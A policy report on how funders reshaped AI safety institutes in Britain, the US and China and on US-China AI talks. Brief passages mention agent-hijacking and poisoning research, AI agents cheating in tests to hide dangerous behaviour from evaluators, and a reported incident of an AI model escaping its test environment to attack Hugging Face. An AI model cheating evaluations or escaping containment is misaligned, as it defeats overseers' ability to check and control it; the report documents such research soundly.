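The Alan Turing Institute opened in 2015 as a national institute for data science and added AI to its remit two years later. Its strategy, "Turing 2.0", promised to direct AI at "some of the thorniest challenges we face as a society" (Alan Turing Institute, 2023). The institute concentrated on health, the environment, and defence and national security, though its researchers also worked on AI ethics, public policy and online safety.

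A panel of independent experts reviewed the institute's first five years and reported in April 2024, while the Conservatives were still in office. The panel found clear value in the work but thought the way the institute was run held it back, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). Early in 2024, more than 180 employees signed a letter about diversity after the institute gave four senior scientific posts to men, the Guardian reported. At the end of the year, 93 signed another letter saying they lacked confidence in the leadership team, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*.

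Managers were already planning to shrink the programme. In March 2025 the chief executive, Jean Innes, told the Financial Times that she wanted to focus on a few practical problems. In April, about three months before the minister's letter, the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said that the institute would take forward 22 of its 104 projects. The other 82 would therefore have to end or move elsewhere.

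### Kyle's letter and the institute's answer

Peter Kyle, the science and technology secretary, wrote to the Turing's chairman, Douglas Gurr, in July 2025. He wanted the institute to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" (AI that Britain controls for itself) first. Other work would have to be "reoriented" to support this, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. He also wanted leaders whose backgrounds suited the change.

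Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding, but he was more careful in his letter. *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025) quotes him acknowledging that the Turing was independent but pointing to its "current reliance on public funding". He said it should still receive the money it needed for its reforms. He promised to hold research funding from defence and security sources at its current level for three years and to place more defence staff inside the institute. But he also said that the government might review the longer-term funding arrangement the next year, only two years into a five-year grant.

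Kyle had little formal power to insist. Alex Chalmers, an editor at the magazine Works in Progress, pointed out in UnHerd (2025) that ministers don't choose the Turing's chief executive or chair and have no say in its strategy. Most of its money comes through EPSRC, which is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Chalmers wrote that under a 2017 law, once the government has approved UKRI's strategy, it can't interfere in UKRI's funding decisions. He reported that Innes and Gurr had told staff they had no plans to change the institute's focus. He expected the two to wait until the politicians lost interest.

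His article appeared on 14 August. The next day Innes and Gurr published a reply agreeing to "step up" the institute's work on defence and security. They called this a duty "at this time of national need", according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025). Health and environment research would continue where it served the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders.

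The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty* quotes another promise from the reply, to do science "which cannot or would not be undertaken by industry or individual universities". Computer Weekly's summary of what Kyle had asked for uses almost the same words, so the institute's leaders seem to have partly reused the minister's wording in their reply.

Innes announced her resignation on 4 September, and Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in a cabinet reshuffle the same month. The government kept Kyle's demand after he left. On 18 September Lord Vallance, a minister, told the House of Lords in a written answer that the government was working with UKRI and the Turing to deliver Kyle's vision, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025).

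A spokesperson for Kyle's former department defended this openly. Quoted in Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025), the spokesperson called the Turing independent and said that, since it relied heavily on public money, it was "fair that we have some kind of input on its future".

### What closed and what survived

In October 2025 the Turing announced a new research programme and said it had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects. That is close to the 82 implied by Girolami's April figures, so the institute had probably decided on most of the reduction before Kyle wrote. It may still have changed its mind over the summer about which projects to keep.

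The total also includes projects that finished on schedule, which lost nothing, and projects that moved to universities, which may have continued with other money. Press reports gave the number without naming all 78 projects, so it is hard to count how many concerned safety or ethics. Chalmers, who approved of the cuts, gave online safety and health inequality as examples of the subjects affected. The Guardian had reported that projects on detecting online harms and on AI's effects on human rights and democracy were among those expected to stop.

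Most of the dropped projects were studies of harm from AI already in use. The evidence for why they were dropped is second-hand but specific. At a staff meeting after Innes resigned, Gurr and other leaders allegedly said that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. They reportedly said first that health and environment work could continue with non-government funding, and later that the institute had to focus on the government's priorities.

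Some of that work continued. The institute kept a project to build "digital twins" of patients' hearts, computer models that doctors can use to plan treatment (Claridge, *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*, 2025). It also kept its weather forecasting system. Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025) lists a further mission to cut emissions from transport, manufacturing and infrastructure. The main addition was a programme to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattacks. Blythe Crawford, a retired Royal Air Force commodore, began reviewing what else the institute could do for defence and intelligence.

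Research on the security of AI models fitted the new demand fairly easily. The Turing published its poisoning experiment with the UK AISI and Anthropic in the same month it announced the cuts. A funder who wants more security research can therefore leave some AI safety work untouched, or even strengthen it, while work on fairness and democracy disappears.

In 2026 UKRI reviewed the institute again. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reported scientific excellence but said that "strategic alignment and value for money are not yet satisfactory". The panel wanted a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. It also asked for clearer governance, a way of measuring value for money that EPSRC would agree to, and the return of outside scientific advice and scrutiny. The institute had until September to write a plan, which independent assessors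 would then judge.

The new chief executive, George Williamson, was well suited to the mission because he came from HMGCC, the government's national security engineering centre, whose work includes building equipment for Britain's spy agencies. In October he told the Guardian that "national resilience" would be the institute's main focus (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). His definition included spotting disinformation backed by foreign states, so the Turing may return to some of the online harms it had stopped studying when hostile governments are behind them.

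Williamson also argued that Britain should have some AI it can use without anyone's permission, because Washington had blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models for a time in June 2026. The Turing can't match the budgets of the big laboratories, but he thought it could build smaller models for start-ups. He also said he had seen no convincing evidence for the probabilities that some people in the industry give for AI wiping out humanity.

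On 30 November 2026, reviewers reported that the Alan Turing Institute had made "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026).

### A funder overriding a charity, or a failing institute

Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, called the Turing's shift to defence a "perversion" of what it was founded to do. He complained that Britain needed a body to give dispassionate advice on the ethical use of AI, and that the government was taking away the obvious candidate while delaying regulation. He did not object to defence research itself, and welcomed some of it. A current employee told Times Higher Education that a single focus was too narrow for a national institute because AI is useful to so many other national priorities.

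The opposing argument is that ministers were right to say the Alan Turing Institute was poorly run and spent public money with little effect. In July 2025 the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wanted the institute "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025). Chalmers thought the Turing had been slow to see the importance of large language models and that people in AI respected its defence team more than the rest of it. In August 2025 staff complained to the Charity Commission, the regulator, that the institute's leaders had misused public funds, created a toxic workplace and failed in the charity's mission.

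The complaint is weaker evidence than it sounds. Chalmers attributed it to staff who had lost their projects and faced redundancy. This gave them a grievance, though it doesn't make them wrong. An earlier complaint had gone to UKRI, and the Turing said an independent investigation of it found no concerns. Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* reports that UKRI passed this earlier complaint to the Turing's own whistleblowing team and did not investigate it directly.

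The dates support the institute's critics on one point, because its governance problems were on record before Labour took office and its managers had decided to cut most of the projects before Kyle wrote. Bad management can explain a smaller programme and a new chief executive, but not why the programme had to be about defence. A minister worried only about waste could have asked for better research on health. Clement-Jones made much the same point when he said that defence was serving as cover for a broader institutional failure.

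By 2026 the two complaints had become hard to separate. UKRI assessed the Turing's performance together with its alignment to national needs, so even an excellent study of heart disease could count against it. Chalmers had said EPSRC's leaders were determined to avoid even appearing to answer to politicians, yet UKRI's reviewers recommended nearly what Kyle had wanted. They may have reached that view themselves after the war in Ukraine and the United States' growing unreliability, or they may have recognised what ministers were likely to fund.

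The Turing's legal independence gave it about six weeks and some room to negotiate. Outside funding was mainly what protected its health and environment work. Research on ethics and digital society seems to have had less outside funding and no supporter in the government.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US government could change its AI Safety Institute without persuading a board of trustees. The Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, and the institute published its strategy in May 2024. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it and gave it new tasks. He said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

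| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lead the government's work on AI safety and trust | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Risks | Emerging risks and the known effects of AI | "Demonstrable" risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Standards | Safety, security, testing, and ways to identify AI-generated content | Voluntary standards, with an emphasis on security |
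| American developers | Voluntary testing agreements | Voluntary testing agreements |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Look for back doors and malign influence in models from adversaries |
| Work abroad | Bring AISIs together in a network | Oppose burdensome foreign rules and secure American dominance of standards |

The table makes the break look sharper than some observers thought it was. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describing CAISI as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson wanted Congress to give the office more money and authority, so he had reason to stress what Republicans and Democrats could both support. But the line on testing agreements supports his description, as does much of what the office did next.

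Some changes came before the renaming. The founding director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's research partners a revised agreement, in which it removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted, asked partners to reduce "ideological bias", and dropped work on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

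Paul Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024, under President Biden, and kept that position at CAISI as its directors changed in 2026.

The testing agreements also survived. The old institute signed the first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In March 2026 Andrew Kane, CAISI's chief of staff, and colleagues described the current agreements to an advisory committee. According to their slides (NIST, 2026), CAISI had privileged access to frontier companies' models before and after release and shared its results with the companies in confidence. The companies waived their terms of service so that testers could try to break the models' safeguards. CAISI had a similar agreement with the UK AISI and worked with outside evaluators such as METR, RAND and SecureBio.

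It also still led a task force called TRAINS, in which federal agencies test AI for risks to national security. The Safety Institute set up the task force in November 2024, after Trump won the election but before he took office. In 2026 the task force's members included the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War.

The topics CAISI's staff could study changed more than their methods. The slides list five areas of focus, none of which contains the word "safety". The areas are spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI sell abroad, following the competition with China, making American systems secure in use, and protecting them from adversaries. In its AI Action Plan, the White House also tells NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks, and wants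 CAISI to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party positions.

One test shows how the staff adapted. In January 2025, the month Trump returned to office, the old institute published experiments on hijacking AI agents. The staff had built an imitation office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. CAISI later added a program that invents attacks, keeps the most effective ones and varies them, because fixed tests tend to make a model look safer than it is. The slides then use the results to show how much more vulnerable Chinese models are. The research would be useful to anyone who runs an AI agent from any country, but the comparison with China gives the administration a reason to fund it.

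CAISI has also published research on how AI agents cheat in tests. Safety researchers worry about this because a model that can cheat in a test might also hide dangerous behaviour from the people checking it. The slides list the subject under the security of AI agents. The label doesn't change the experiment, but it may affect who reads the result.

The office's advice is now aimed less at developers and more at testers. In 2024 the Safety Institute drafted 800-1, guidelines on how developers should prevent misuse of powerful models. The March 2026 slides list 800-2 on running automated tests, 800-3 on the statistics of testing and 800-4 on monitoring models after release. These appear under a heading about evaluation, which may be why 800-1 is missing. CAISI was also preparing advice on preventing distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model.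 Preventing this protects companies from competitors, but it has little to do with protecting the public from those companies.

CAISI's staff kept much of the technical work by choosing questions that also mattered to a government preoccupied with security and China. They could not keep the work on fairness or content tracing, which the new administration objected to. In June 2026 the administration also took away their right to publish, despite their technical value.

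### "Safety" becomes "Security" in Britain

The UK AISI changed its name four months before its American counterpart. Kyle, again the minister responsible, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on the most serious risks. The institute would set up a team with the Home Office to study how criminals use AI, for example to produce images of child abuse or commit fraud.

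A letter that year from the science department, DSIT, describes closer work with defence scientists, the security services and the National Cyber Security Centre. It then cites the *International AI Safety Report* to argue for attention to future risks as well, including those from AI acting without "the checks and balances of people directing them". Although the letter mostly explains an institute devoted to security, it still covers loss of control.

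Bias and free speech had never been a large part of the institute's work, so dropping them changed that work fairly little. It continued to test for self-replication and for help with biological weapons, and to fund research on society-wide risks. It even started the Alignment Project five months after the word "safety" was removed from its name.

The British government has been returning to the word "safety". When Jade Leung changed jobs in September 2026, the Cabinet Office credited her with supporting Britain's leadership on "AI safety and security". By then Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. In October his government said it would consider protecting hospitals and utilities against loss of control over AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It assigned the UK AISI and the National Cyber Security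 Centre to work out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents. Such an incident might spread faster than the emergencies governments normally plan for. The institute was also testing the newest models, after working with their developers and the American government.

This does not prove that the UK AISI is independent. No minister asked it to stop studying loss of control, so nobody knows whether it could have refused. The government did change its demands on bias and free speech, and the institute gave way. Ministers may not have decided what to demand next. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, finds that the government wants to lead on regulation but is struggling to agree on which risks the rules should cover. An office with clear views and good data has more influence while ministers are undecided.

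Williamson, who heads the charity, is sceptical of the risk of extinction, although an office of the government that funds the charity prepares for it. The charity's freer legal form has not led to more work on the most severe risks.

### BAAI and a limit set from abroad

BAAI's funders in Beijing announced no change in their demands, but the American government made a new one. It has no authority over the laboratory but considerable authority over its possible partners. On 25 March 2025, six weeks after CnAISDA's launch in Paris, the Commerce Department added BAAI to the Entity List, along with other organisations that it said were developing advanced AI, supercomputers or AI chips for Chinese users with close ties to the military. BAAI protested that the decision had no factual basis. The department did not publish its evidence, as is normal with such listings, and its stated grounds did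 not concern BAAI's safety work.

The listing's legal effect is narrower than the harm to international cooperation on AI's risks that The Wire China expected. An American needs a licence to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by the export rules, and the department will usually refuse one. Published papers and openly available code are outside the rules, so an American researcher can cite BAAI's work or listen to a talk in Beijing, but would need legal advice before sharing an unpublished test for dangerous knowledge of biology. The Shanghai AI Laboratory said it lacked unpublished tests of that kind.

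People often avoid more than the law forbids. In May 2019, after the United States put Huawei on the same list, the engineering society IEEE barred the company's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within a week, after the Commerce Department explained that peer review was allowed. IEEE has lawyers and could get a quick answer from the government, but a university laboratory that is unsure whether it may hold a joint workshop can just choose another partner.

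BAAI's record fits that pattern but doesn't prove it. In June 2024, the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot, Baichuan and ModelBest discussed AGI together on stage at its annual conference. After the listing, its staff were missing from both the Shanghai statement and the 2026 Singapore Consensus. But other Chinese institutes had become more active in safety, so BAAI might have dropped out of these meetings even if it had not been sanctioned.

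Foreign contact continued. Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, who both work in Canada, gave talks at BAAI's conference in June 2025, ten weeks after the listing. Bengio's was about avoiding catastrophic risks from AI agents. Zhipu had been on the Entity List since January 2025, yet the framework it helped write under its new name, Z.ai, cites American and British government research. Published ideas can still spread, but the listing makes it harder to develop a new test together, because that takes trust and unpublished material.

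The Turing and CAISI had to change what they worked on to satisfy their funders. BAAI could keep its subjects and its funding and still become less useful for spreading safety norms between political systems, and no charter or domestic funding source would have prevented that.

### The missing Chinese cases

No dispute between a Chinese AI institute and its funder is as well documented as the Turing's. The British dispute is well documented because Politico obtained Kyle's letter, employees talked to newspapers and complained to a regulator, and a minister had to answer a question in the House of Lords. In the American case, two former officials spoke to the Associated Press. Chinese researchers have fewer ways to make a disagreement public, and they risk more by doing so. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had detained Zhu Hengpeng, the deputy director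 of an economics institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank, after he criticised Xi Jinping's handling of the economy in a private chat group. Outsiders learned of the detention about five months after it happened.

An institute that never publicly disagrees with its government may simply agree with it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's researchers and the city's officials, for example, may both want better tests of Chinese models. But a system of prior approval also produces silence, because a researcher who needs permission to publish can be overruled before anyone outside hears of the disagreement. In 2020, CNN reported that the Chinese government had ordered that papers on the origins of Covid-19 receive official approval before submission to a journal. Foreign journalists learned of the order because two Chinese universities posted the instructions on their websites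 and then removed them.

The quarrels may also have taken place without anyone with access writing about them in a language or place that foreign scholars search. Outsiders have little on BAAI beyond its own announcements and those of the government. If the same were true of the Turing, they would read that Innes left because her "organisational transformation" was concluding, and that the new programme would make Britain "more secure, healthy and resilient". The changes would look like an orderly modernisation, and outsiders would not know about the 93 signatures, the redundancies or the alleged remark about digital society.

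A few Chinese documents contain possible signs of a redirected agenda. The national standard for generative AI, for instance, dropped biological weapons and deception by AI at an early stage. Officials may have overruled the specialists, or the specialists may have decided that such risks didn't belong in a standard for chatbots, and the text doesn't show which. Huang Tiejun's decision to leave BAAI's name off his paper on loss of control is just as ambiguous.

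The clearest public change in Beijing's demands has been towards safety work. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China needed monitoring, early warning and emergency response for the risks of AI, and in July 2026 he spoke of loss of control. The Shanghai laboratory published its framework, with its yellow lines for early warning, three months after the Politburo speech. This was not simply obedience, since the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed yellow lines in July 2024, nine months before that speech. Xi has not publicly turned against the laboratory's tests, so it is unknown whether the city would keep paying for them if he did.

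## Whether governments and companies adopted the norms

Zhou Bowen proposed yellow lines nine months before Xi asked for early warning of AI's risks, but that doesn't show that Xi got the idea from Zhou. Following one norm from text to text is a better way to find out whether institutes' ideas reach the people who can enforce them. A suitable norm is that developers should set risk thresholds in advance and act when a model reaches one. Its wording is distinctive, and a company that obeys it may have to delay a product.

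### Risk thresholds from Seoul to Beijing

The norm started at the AI company Anthropic, which published a policy in September 2023 that tied stricter safeguards to particular abilities of its models. Britain and South Korea, the co-hosts of the Seoul summit, turned this approach into a joint pledge in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish their risk thresholds before the Paris summit, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

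Zhipu was at first the only company from mainland China to sign the pledge. Singer and colleagues report that two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed on the sidelines of the Paris summit. The heads of Zhipu and 01.AI had both met the scientists at the Beijing dialogue that BAAI, a government-funded institute, hosted in March 2024. The dialogue could plausibly have influenced both companies' decisions to sign, though they might have signed anyway.

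The 17 companies that signed China's own commitments in December 2024 did so through the AI Industry Alliance, which has close ties to the state. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, found that four central government bodies, including the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, had led its founding in 2017. Companies made up 511 of its 567 listed members, but state-owned firms and government bodies held nearly half the places in the top tier. The alliance also helped distribute public money. The winner of its 2018 medical AI competition received 6 million yuan in research subsidies and 20 million from a state-backed fund. Young companies therefore had good reasons to sign that were unrelated to catastrophic risk.

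Singer and colleagues call the alliance's text a domestic version of the Seoul pledge. They describe the Seoul text as a promise to set concrete thresholds, but mention no thresholds in the Chinese text, whose signatories promised measures such as red-teaming. A company that has promised only to test its models can find one dangerous and still release it without breaking that promise.

In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that leading research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the framework. The drafters warned that models pick up knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommended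 leaving such material out of training data. They also wanted people to keep the final say over AI systems, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official-style explainer of the framework, considered its coverage of these extreme risks one of its most important additions.

The drafters proposed that regulators grade AI systems by how intelligent they are, what people use them for and how widely they use them, rather than asking companies to set their own thresholds. A very capable model that nobody has deployed could therefore get a lower grade than a weaker one that helps to run a power grid. That is sensible for ordinary accidents, but the Seoul signatories had promised to catch a dangerous model before anyone used it.

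| Text | Who promoted it | What happened to the threshold | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | British and South Korean governments | Companies set thresholds and hold back models that exceed them | Nobody by law; three Chinese signatories |
| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT helps to lead | Singer and colleagues mention none | Nobody by law; 17 signatories |
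| Shanghai framework, July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Yellow and red lines, some with test scores attached | Nobody |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | TC260 and the emergency response centre | Grades based on intelligence, use and scale | Nobody, unless regulators adopt it |

The threshold stayed in the laboratory's document but was dropped from the official one two months later. The official text could still have more effect. Sheehan and Singer compare it to NIST's voluntary guide to managing AI risks, but expect Chinese officials to turn theirs into binding rules much faster. TC260 published a plan for standards four months after the framework's first version, and standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by the following autumn. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. But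 labelling was an easy case, because China had required labels on deepfakes since its 2022 rules and labels help officials control information. A standard on weapons or loss of control might take much longer.

California made the norm law without a government-funded institute leading the effort. In the same month as Framework 2.0, it passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their thresholds for catastrophic risks and follow their own policies, and fines those that don't. In China, the closest step to compliance with the Seoul pledge came in July 2026, when Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) helped write a framework with warning levels for open-weight models. The framework would fulfil the pledge only if Z.ai applied those levels to its own releases, and the company had released GLM-5.2 the month before.

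### How CnAISDA came about

A Chinese AISI went from public discussion to launch in only eight months. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns about AI risk, was on a panel with Chinese experts, several of whom responded to his comments with enthusiasm for a Chinese institute. Singer and colleagues found no earlier sign that China might set one up.

In July the Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years. Its decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", in a passage that also dealt with pandemics and cybersecurity. Singer and colleagues note that the decision did not specify which risks the system would cover, and that the official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". The Economist,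 which MIRI quotes, went beyond the text when it took the decision as Xi's clearest signal so far that he shared some of the fears about AI endangering humanity. A senior official from Jiangsu province was more explicit than the decision and called in the People's Daily for research on "frontier safety technology".

The panel is unlikely to have influenced the plenum's decision, because a group under Xi had been drafting it since late 2023. The decision probably helped the panel's cause, however, since supporters of a Chinese AISI could now cite the Central Committee, and some took the decision as a sign that the leadership cared about frontier risks.

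Over the next few months, rival groups tried to become the national institute. Zeng Yi had already announced his Chinese AI Safety Network in June, and new institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai. In September, Zeng's slide at the United Nations mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and presented it as roughly equivalent to an AISI. That is a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. Someone had therefore settled on the name, and probably on a network, about five months before the Paris launch. (MIRI dates the association's founding to June 2025, but that is when Singer and colleagues published their study of it.)

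China changed the foreign model considerably in adopting it. The document from Paris mentions evaluation, research and standard setting, which closely match the three functions that Britain announced for its AISI in 2023. Yet CnAISDA only represented China abroad and did not take on the domestic testing that British staff were doing on a budget of about £50 million a year.

The institutes' role is easy to show in this case, because their own staff proposed the body and then ran it. BAAI hosted the first public discussion, and most of the leaders came from Tsinghua. The institutes gained a seat for themselves in foreign meetings. This required nothing of the companies, which may be why the government could agree to it so quickly.

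### What Chinese leaders said

Chinese officials were speaking publicly about losing control of AI before the Bletchley summit. In July 2023 Britain, then president of the UN Security Council, called the council's first meeting on AI. MIRI's collection of statements includes the speech by China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, who asked for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" and for people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng Yi spoke as an expert at the same meeting and warned of human extinction. One of them may have influenced the other, or both may have drawn on an existing discussion in Beijing.

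The ambassador's words make it harder to credit CnAISDA with the Politburo's language at its April 2025 study session. Singer and colleagues suggest that the people behind the association may have influenced the session, whose official summary called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". This wording resembles the early-warning thresholds that the scientists had proposed in Venice. But China's Emergency Response Law of 2007, which covers disasters and epidemics, already had chapters on monitoring and early warning and on emergency response. An official who wanted to treat AI as another public hazard could have copied the wording from that law.

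The choice of lecturer supports the same conclusion. An outside expert usually addresses these sessions, and in April 2025 it was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of CnAISDA. Members could still have contributed to the briefing papers, which are unpublished.

Xi's public remarks on AI have changed. In a 2018 letter to the first World AI Conference, he wrote that AI would raise "new issues" in law, security, employment, ethics and governance (quoted in Thome, 2026, *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*). In July 2026 he attended for the first time and spoke of preventing loss of control. One leading safety researcher joked at the conference that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and colleagues, points out that Xi separated risks inside AI systems from risks outside them. Western researchers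 similarly distinguish between a system that misbehaves and a person who misuses it.

These ideas may have reached Xi's speech through Framework 2.0. Laboratories and universities contributed to the framework, which put loss of control first among its principles for trustworthy AI ten months before Xi spoke. However, no public record shows who wrote the speech. If the ideas did spread this way, the influence came through a standards committee, which is less visible than a meeting with a famous foreign scientist but probably more common.

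Similar wording can also suggest foreign influence where there may have been none. In September 2026, Xi stood beside Trump at the White House and said that AI should stay "always under human control". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, thought the remark echoed speakers at the Security Council the day before, including Yoshua Bengio. But China's 2021 ethical norms already contained almost the same phrase. Xue Lan's advisory body produced those norms, so he may have helped to put the phrase into official use without a foreign source.

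### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety, Chow reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). The American side proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had held one in Geneva in May 2024, during the Biden administration.

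Six days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a further dialogue in November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published the day before the announcement, said that the leaders had finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement. The White House also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

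The details were still missing two months later. Bessent said on 11 November that the new dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel also needs a threshold, because without one an official who learns that a model has broken out of a test has to guess whether the incident is serious enough to call the other side. Brookings was still discussing the two governments' plans on 23 November, in the online event *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

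Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control.

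Bessent was more specific the next day, saying that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The scope is unclear, because he spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". Even the narrower version would extend the agreement of November 2024, when Xi and President Biden said that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua had spent years discussing AI and national security with American think tanks, which may have made agreement easier. The two militaries also had their own reasons to keep commanders in charge.

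No AI institute appears in the published accounts of these talks. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He, the Chinese vice premier responsible for the economy, led them, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September exchange as part of trade consultations. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, not the Treasury. Its staff may have advised Bessent, and CnAISDA's members may have advised He, but neither government has said so.

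Experts had been discussing the idea of mutual warnings. Two Tsinghua institutes helped host a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination in July 2025. A year later, Alvin Wang Graylin heard speakers in Shanghai propose a common list of incident types, a form for reporting them and thresholds for deciding which were urgent. Their precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which reduced the danger of collisions between the American and Soviet navies. Graylin and colleagues published an account of the proposal before the September talks, so it was available to the Treasury, but that does not show that anyone there had read it.

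Events may have done more to persuade the Americans. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The administration then proposed the notification system, even though Trump was telling the UN that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The leaders had already decided in May to hold talks, so the attack can't explain that decision, but it gave both governments an obvious example of an incident that would call for a warning.

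### Ideas moving out of China

Chinese institutes have adopted more from abroad than foreigners have adopted from them. Chinese researchers published SALAD-Bench, a set of safety tests that covers weapons, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation, and researchers in other countries have used it in their papers. In 2024 a team led from Stanford and other American universities built AIR-Bench, whose risk categories come from company policies and from government rules, including China's. In both cases the adopters were researchers looking for good questions. The Shanghai laboratory borrowed more, building part of its testing on British software and using a British think tank's categories of attackers.

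China's argument for open models has had more success. When Fu Ying announced CnAISDA in February 2025, she disputed Bengio's warnings about releasing powerful models openly. She conceded that open models might be easier to misuse, but argued that more people could find faults in them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, made a related case to the Security Council in September 2026. His staff had tried to use closed American models against the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead, which Loke identifies as GLM-5.2.

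Delangue's evidence came from his own company, Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. Fu's article probably did not influence him. Meanwhile, Framework 2.0 had moved closer to Bengio's position, warning that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Its remedy was weak, since it called only for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

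### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The Chinese government has also created a way to spread its ideas that doesn't depend on institutes. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy.

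WAICO mainly offers help with using AI. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. There is demand for this help. Graylin reports that in the more than 1,500 submissions sent before the UN's meeting on AI governance in Geneva, governments gave priority to building their own capacity, while most groups outside government put safety first.

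Some members are suspicious of safety rules. Pakistan told the Security Council that countries must not use safety as a reason to deny others technology, which Roytburg took as a criticism of American limits on chip exports. A developing country may learn in WAICO that the main danger is being left out, whereas in the AISI network it would learn mostly about testing advanced models, which few developing countries build.

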